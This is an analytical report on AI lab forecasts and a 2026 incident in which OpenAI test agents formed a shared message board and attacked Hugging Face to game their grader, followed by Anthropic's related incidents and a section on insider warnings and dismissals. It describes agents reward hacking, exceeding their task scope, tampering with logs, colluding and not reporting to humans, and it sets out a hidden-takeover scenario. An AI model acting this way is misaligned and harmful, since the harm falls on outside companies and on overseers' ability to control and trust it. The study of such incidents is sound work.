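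- Accurate knowledge of their own states (Sutskever, 2024): not yet tested, because he was talking about superintelligent systems and set no date. The early evidence is in his favour, since Claude Opus 4.1 could already do this about a fifth of the time under laboratory conditions.
- Recognising a test: kept, if this counts as the self-awareness that Sutskever predicted. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI do it often enough to weaken the labs' safety tests.
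- Safe Superintelligence's plan to release nothing before superintelligence (2024): not yet tested. The company has apparently released nothing, but Sutskever has said that the plan may change.

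## Predictions of cooperating agents, and the 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents separately and had tried to keep them from communicating. Labs had predicted for years that agents would work in groups, but they mostly meant groups that people would set up and direct.

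### What the labs expected

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of progress towards AGI. The levels are, in order, chatbots, systems that can reason, agents that can act, systems that can help invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The reported scale had no dates and didn't specify whether a level-five system would be one model or thousands of agents with different jobs.

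In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of one very capable model and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. The essay was mainly about benefits such as curing diseases, so its copies collaborate on things people want done.

Later predictions focused more on the risks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, and that safety research had concentrated too much on single systems. A month later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked what goals a country of geniuses might have and whether it might be hostile. Both labs had therefore publicly warned that a group of AIs could be dangerous in ways nobody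 intended.

Neither warning described what happened at OpenAI. The DeepMind researchers were mainly concerned with agents that trade and delegate across networks, and Amodei with AI much more capable than the models of mid-2026. OpenAI's tests depended on a more basic assumption, that agents in separate runs would stay separate.

### Moltbook

Before the attack, the best-known example of AI agents gathering in large numbers was Moltbook, a social network that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Agents could post there, and people were only supposed to watch. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion and to be discussing how to talk without people reading. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

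Much of this turned out to be wrong or unsupported when people checked it. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to verify whether an AI or a person had written a post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, looked into three popular screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. David Holtz of Columbia University studied the site's first few days and found that more than nine in ten comments got no reply.

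Posts about forming a collective are weak evidence of cooperation because they are easy to write and fake. It is much better evidence if agents answer one another, split up a job and achieve something that none of them could have achieved alone. The agents at OpenAI did all three, while few of Moltbook's agents even answered one another.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

The main sources on the attack are two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. It invited two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate, and they wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Both reports draw on the agents' written reasoning, so their descriptions of what an agent wanted or believed rely on what it wrote.

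The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. Each problem gives an agent a piece of software with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. Many of the problems are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw can't be used to get the flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate of 30% to 40%.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI, these were 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they tried riskier things as they put in more effort. Some had budgets that let them run for days.

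OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used. Late on 8 July, one agent used the service to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

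Agents had made such a board before. OpenAI traced the practice back to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage and unintentionally erased the messages. The managers handling the outage didn't know what the board was or why it mattered. Agents had a new board running about a day after the tests resumed.

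Within hours, the agents on the new board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag, and they therefore set out to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

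This mistake led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents hoped that data stored there would show them how the grader worked. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 agents active on the board during that period, more than 90% joined the attack. The agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

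Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something external ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to investigate. It told the public two days later and then paused some of its training.

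### How the agents divided the work

The agents organised themselves quickly, though not always well. The agent that started the board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more budget left. The newer agent decided to delegate rather than try to "own everything". While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

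OpenAI found that other agents specialised in looking for weaknesses, searching for passwords or handling communication. Agents also invented rules for sharing, which let an agent claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, before replacing a shared file whose owner had gone quiet, an agent looked up how another agent had handled a similar problem and announced a countdown. It replaced the file when nobody objected, and the owner later came back and thanked it.

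The rules often failed. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least one agent still acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

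Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with very long runs. This is a judgement, since nobody ran the comparison. But some of the group's experiments could only work with more than one agent. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so another agent has to be there to learn what happens next.

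### Agents that risked their own tasks

Many of these experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer accepted "permadeath" as a condition of going ahead. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its gut was against the idea, but it kept its promise.

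A simple calculation explains why an agent might volunteer for an experiment that would end its run. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and the experiment has a 10% chance of showing 200 other agents how to pass theirs. Volunteering gives up 0.02 expected passes and adds 20. The trade makes sense only if the agent puts some value on other agents' passes.

The volunteering was less selfless than it sounds, because many volunteers thought they had almost no chance of success left. They expected the grader to disqualify them for having seen the flag too early. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero", before agreeing to end a run that had a very large budget left. An agent with better prospects had proposed one of the risky experiments itself, but dropped out minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

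OpenAI trains some agents to delegate to one another and work as a team, in pursuit of the kind of system at the top of its five-level scale. It believes that the unauthorised messaging began when models carried this habit over to tasks where they were supposed to work alone. Such messaging became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

### Whether the agents knew it was wrong

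Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A few refused to take part, and OpenAI quoted one that called the attack "clearly unethical". While the group was breaking into a company's servers, one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

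None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting what was happening. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, or that they had no way to do it. Others reported problems to the message board, as though it were the authority.

Peer pressure seems to have worked on the agents much as it works on people. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and did not raise its doubts again.

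### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days, and the extra time made a large difference. On their third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which appears all over the messages, was the name of the agent that coordinated much of the work. Until then they had thought it was a stage of some project.

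OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators focused on the last week of that period. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, the break-in at OpenAI that continued until 19 July, or OpenAI's safeguards and response. They also agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It capped the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning at thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They stated that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admitted they worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this worry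 affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings.

The investigation's most awkward limit is that its three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often favored the agent it was reading about. They warned that its analysis may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

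The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of the agents' goals. OpenAI's report matches the investigators' account of the main events, but it isn't independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew on their work and both used OpenAI's data.

Later discoveries have made the limits on the investigation's scope look more serious. In September, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. Willison also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and asked whether the company had tried to cover it up. The two cases suggest that the July attack was part of the wider pattern that the investigators had agreed not to look for, though neither proves a cover-up.

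### What Cotra got wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, studies the risk that AI could take over from people, so she was better prepared than most for an incident like this. Afterwards she listed five things she had been very wrong about when she started.

1. She thought that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers. In fact about 1,200 separate agents had found one another, and 700 of them took part in the attack.
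2. She had read that agents were "leaving notes" and suspected a garbled account of something routine. The agents had several channels and used the main one tens of thousands of times in less than a week.
3. She thought the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. They already had a way to produce the answers, and most wanted to learn about the grader.
4. She had not expected agents to risk their own tasks for others, or to press each other into doing so.
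5. She had never seen agents make sophisticated attempts to hide misbehaviour, but some of these tampered with the records of their own actions in order to fool the grader.

Cotra's third mistake was common. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explained the attack as an attempt to reach a server that might hold the answer key, and described the attacker as a single AI. That was a reasonable reading of what OpenAI had disclosed by then. Her other mistakes were of degree, since she had already heard that several models were involved and that they left notes, but didn't expect so much of it.

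Other people who work on AI risk were startled too. According to Platformer, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that LessWrong readers would have dismissed the events as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as a story. This suggests that those readers were familiar with the general idea but had expected real events to be less dramatic.

### A step towards takeover, or a hunt for marks?

Cotra, writing for herself rather than METR, thought the incident felt like more than half the way to a full AI takeover. She compared it with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its code passed. In July, more than a thousand agents ran research projects that lasted longer than any single agent.

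She then imagined another jump of the same size. Agents might try to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, and she expected frontier agents to be able to do this within six months. The group could interfere with the systems meant to find it and recruit newer models as the company built them. If the company kept handing more of its work to those models, the group could end up controlling the company while governments and armies depended on its products.

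The opposing view is that the agents were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI described attempts to cheat as a primary driver of the incident and classed it as reward hacking, a problem at least a decade old in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. In a blog post that summer, *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner reported the argument that labs had already fixed smaller versions of this problem, such as models that cheated on coding tests, and would fix new ones as they appeared.

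The investigators' data on motives mostly support this view. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining passwords or computers for the group to use | 66 |
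| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting a fresh copy of the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of the agents were interested in the grader, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The investigators found little reasoning about how to avoid being detected by humans, and Cotra also thinks the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Some agents lost interest when the attack produced nothing useful about the grader.

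But the third row makes the test-score explanation less reassuring. Two-thirds of the agents wanted access or equipment that might be useful later, whatever the group was doing, and some stopped reasoning about their own tasks. A group that gains power over other people's computers to pass a test still has that power, and the agents' modest aims did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face. Even ndurner, who thought the models had remained open to human correction this time, wrote that gaming tests is "exactly where a less corrigible successor would hide".

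Both views can be right about July. They disagree about whether labs will be able to train this behaviour out of models faster than the models become more capable. Some of OpenAI's results are encouraging. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also found that its current monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about the attack when it designed that check, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a new kind of attack.

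Cotra's "more than half" is hard to assess because there is no scale for measuring a takeover. She was comparing the agents' cooperation and ambition, which had clearly increased a great deal since early 2026. Her scenario also requires agents to stay hidden for months inside a company that is now looking for them, and to gain control over people as well as computers. The July agents lasted a few days and came into conflict over shared files. Her forecast that agents could set up a hidden group within six months is more useful than the percentage because it gives a timeframe.

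### Anthropic's incidents that summer

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three break-ins by Claude, which involved six of those runs. A mistaken internet connection had made the break-ins possible. Anthropic reported no cooperation between agents.

Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

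- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the invented target. In all four runs it came to recognise that the systems were real, and in none did it stop for that reason. It reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself into believing it was still in a simulation.
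- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledged that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It also stressed that its models had used an open path, whereas OpenAI's had broken out, so it considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

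A month later, Anthropic was more critical of itself. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute had reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access, so Anthropic could not blame a mistaken connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company named two alignment problems alongside the security failure. Its models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

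The same post describes an experiment that bears on the dispute about OpenAI's agents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, much as OpenAI's agents had. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding small cheats can lead to much larger ones, and that a lab can reduce the danger by cleaning up its training tasks. But cleaning them up is not easy. When Anthropic checked its tasks in the spring, it had to withdraw more than 10% of them until it could fix them, and it later found that reviewers had wrongly cleared some others.

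The European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026 and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What the labs foresaw

The labs foresaw that agents would divide work and share what they learned, and people at two labs had warned that groups of AIs might be dangerous. Those public warnings did not include the possibility that agents a lab had kept apart would find each other and form a group by themselves, or that ordinary models would do this over something as trivial as a test they couldn't pass.

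OpenAI had less excuse than the others, because one of its teams had already noticed an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such warning signs or failed to act on them.

### Verdicts

- AI that can do the work of an organisation (OpenAI's scale, 2024): not yet tested, because the scale has no dates. The July agents had managers, specialists and handovers, but they spent days on a problem that they didn't have.
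- Copies of one model that can collaborate as people do (Amodei, 2024): kept. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model. They were far from being a country of geniuses.
- Groups of AIs that pose dangers nobody intended (Google DeepMind researchers, 2025, and Amodei, 2026): kept on a small scale. The larger dangers they described have not occurred.
- Test agents that stay isolated from one another (OpenAI's working assumption until July 2026): broken, first in training in May and then in the attack.
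- Agents capable of keeping a hidden group running inside an AI company (Cotra, August 2026): not yet tested. Her six months end in February 2027.

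## What insiders could say: exit agreements, resignations and dismissals

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account came from The New York Times, and twenty House Democrats repeated it in a letter to Altman, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). Staff often learn of problems long before the public does, but until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet about them.

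### How the exit agreements worked

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The units vested, meaning employees came to own them, over time. The agreements put those units at risk in four steps.

1. OpenAI's equity documents required people who left to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep even their vested units.
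2. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and it forbade the signer to reveal that the agreement existed.
3. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose the units.
4. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in its occasional share sales, the main way to turn units into money. It could therefore make a critic's units nearly worthless without cancelling them.

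Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement when he left in April 2024. His refusal put about $1.7 million at risk, most of what his family owned.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. But the threat of losing equity can deter criticism even if nobody carries it out. Someone with $1.7 million in units who sees a 5% chance of losing them for publishing one critical essay faces an expected loss of $85,000. Altman's claim not to have known about the provision became harder to believe when Piper published the founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity. The documents gave OpenAI wide powers to reclaim units, and Altman had signed them in April 2023, though he may not have read them closely.

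OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them, and removed the ban from its standard exit papers.

Anthropic had used a milder version, in which departing employees who refused to sign gave up severance pay rather than shares they had already earned. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that its severance agreements had until recently included non-disparagement clauses by default. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it.

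The same month, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, Reuters reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that the agreements had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's permission before disclosing information to the authorities. If so, the agreements restricted reports of possible crimes as well as public criticism.

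Several members of Congress followed up that summer. Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI to prove that it was not silencing staff, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman about a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and asked whether it followed the same rule itself.

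### "Right to Warn" and the law that followed

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. VentureBeat reprinted the letter in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*.

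The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked labs to drop bans on risk-related criticism, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked labs not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

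The last request was the most contentious. A lab could fairly object that "risk-related" information might include the design of an unreleased model, and that executives who expect leaks may tell their safety staff less. The signatories partly anticipated this by making publication a last resort and accepting that staff should protect trade secrets, but someone still has to decide when the other channels have failed.

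OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline is less useful for complaints about the people who run the company than for reporting a careless manager.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, met some of these demands. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report activities by their company that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not give the same protection to someone who talks to a journalist or an outside safety group.

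Staff may feel unable to speak even without a ban on criticism. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

### The warnings of 2026

Three departures became public within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He was well placed to know how Anthropic guarded against misuse, but he described no particular failure, so others could check little of his account.

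Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She had been a researcher there for two years and had worked on how the company built and priced its models. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated rules, but she predicted in The New York Times that advertising would eventually give the company an incentive to exploit what users had confided to its chatbot.

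OpenAI dismissed the third person, Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who worked on product policy, after she objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, cited The Wall Street Journal's report that she had also thought the safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI said that it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her objections were unrelated. She called the allegation false.

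In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, a much larger group spoke up while still employed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies by 29 July, and more than 1,300 by early September. It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately "pacing" that research. These might include ways to verify that a rival has slowed down.

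The signatories asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown, though press reports often described their request as a call for the slowdown itself. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depended on coordination. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

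Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their support makes the statement hard to dismiss as the work of a discontented minority, and it made signing less risky for junior staff. A slowdown that bound every company equally would let the leading labs keep their lead, so the signatories were not clearly asking for something against their employers' interests.

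Jacob Coxon's resignation on 7 September was more damaging. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had convinced themselves that they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

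Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said more senior employees tended to be more worried.

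Hubinger works closely with the models, but his 10% is still a personal estimate. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because his job includes knowing what plans Anthropic has. He made it while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

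David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in The Atlantic in early October that he had quit. He had probably seen how the company's public accounts of its safety work compared with the work itself. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer worked for AI that could go rogue during a test. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

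Robinson wanted AI labs to learn from nuclear power stations, which use several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The July attack fits his argument well, since it depended on an outage, an erased message board, impossible tasks and monitoring that wasn't running. One weakness in the comparison is that engineers know a good deal about how a reactor fails, while a lab may first learn what a new model can do by testing it. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers, and keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage.

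### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang had coined the term "pacing" and helped run OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

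OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It did not specify the policies or the information. OpenAI insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

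The three described different reasons for their dismissals:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. She then clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

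In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. They also denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the story had damaged their efforts to get labs to limit such designs.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the investigators of the attack. The dismissals followed the arrest of another OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive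 meeting room, which may explain why the company was so worried about leaks.

Korbak's job gave him a good reason to message Greenblatt, but not necessarily to set the messages to disappear. Many people who work on security routinely use that setting. If the messages are gone, no one can use them to prove a leak or clear the researchers.

The public documents don't settle the matter. They include the researchers' letter, their posts on X, OpenAI's statement, and an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR. In the memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. Balesni says he coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, who could confirm or deny this.

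Two facts make it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for their opinions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had both signed the statement on pacing, so Wang's best-known idea had support among the company's senior leaders. OpenAI also kept working with METR. Balesni had feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop, but in November METR was one of the four organisations it let into the company.

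The researchers' complaint about unclear rules is more convincing. They said people were now guessing "where the line is", and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. With a public rule, Korbak would have known in advance whether he could discuss an investigation over Signal. Without one, a cautious employee will probably talk to outsiders less, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

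In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team. He said the reason was that he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He had also written to the board about weak security. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. OpenAI later said that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his dismissal.

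On 29 October the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. They could not force him to answer, because a letter from individual members is not a subpoena.

California's whistleblower law may not help the researchers much either. It does not protect conversations with Greenblatt or METR, though it would cover concerns about a catastrophic danger that the researchers had raised with their managers.

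### What the chief executives promised

Two members of Congress were pressing OpenAI about outside scrutiny before the dismissals. On 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published his complaint that the Hugging Face investigation had been too limited and that OpenAI had not released its logs. A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

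On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Korbak and colleagues described this as a promise of "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman also backed Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down.

The promise about evaluators has produced results that outsiders can see. OpenAI began its embedded assessments in November, the same month as METR's two better-informed reports on Anthropic. It is still unclear how much the evaluators will be free to publish, given how much Anthropic redacted.

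The labs did less to slow down. OpenAI did pause some training and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. But earlier that month it had told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, and in November both labs released new flagship models. Amodei and Altman could fairly reply that they had asked for a collective slowdown, and that Trump had refused to slow AI development.

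### How far to trust insiders

People who leave a lab and write about it are not a random sample of its staff. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 are alarmed about safety. In one year, ten alarmed employees and 20 contented ones leave. If the ten all publish warnings and the 20 start new jobs without commenting, the public reads ten warnings and no reassurance, though 95% of the staff were content. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in 2024 that most of OpenAI's employees seemed content and that its jobs were still highly sought after.

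Before May 2024, the bias at OpenAI was in the opposite direction. All 30 people who left might have kept quiet to protect their units, so their silence would not have shown that they were content.

Unsold shares and new employers can also bias what former employees say, but Coxon is hard to accuse of favouring a rival, because he criticised both labs he had worked for. Hubinger and Marks had even less to gain, since they were criticising their own employer shortly before it went public. A senior employee would be unlikely to tell future shareholders that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence unless he believed it, even at Anthropic, which tolerates such talk more than most companies would and whose founders have always said that AI could be catastrophic.

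The best test is to compare what insiders said with what came out later.

| Claim | Who made it | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened leavers' vested units | Former staff, through Vox (2024) | OpenAI's own documents confirmed it |
| The Superalignment team was short of computing power | Leike (2024) | Several anonymous colleagues agreed, but OpenAI has published no figures |
| OpenAI rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o | Staff, through The Washington Post (2024) | OpenAI admitted that the launch was "stressful" but denied cutting corners |
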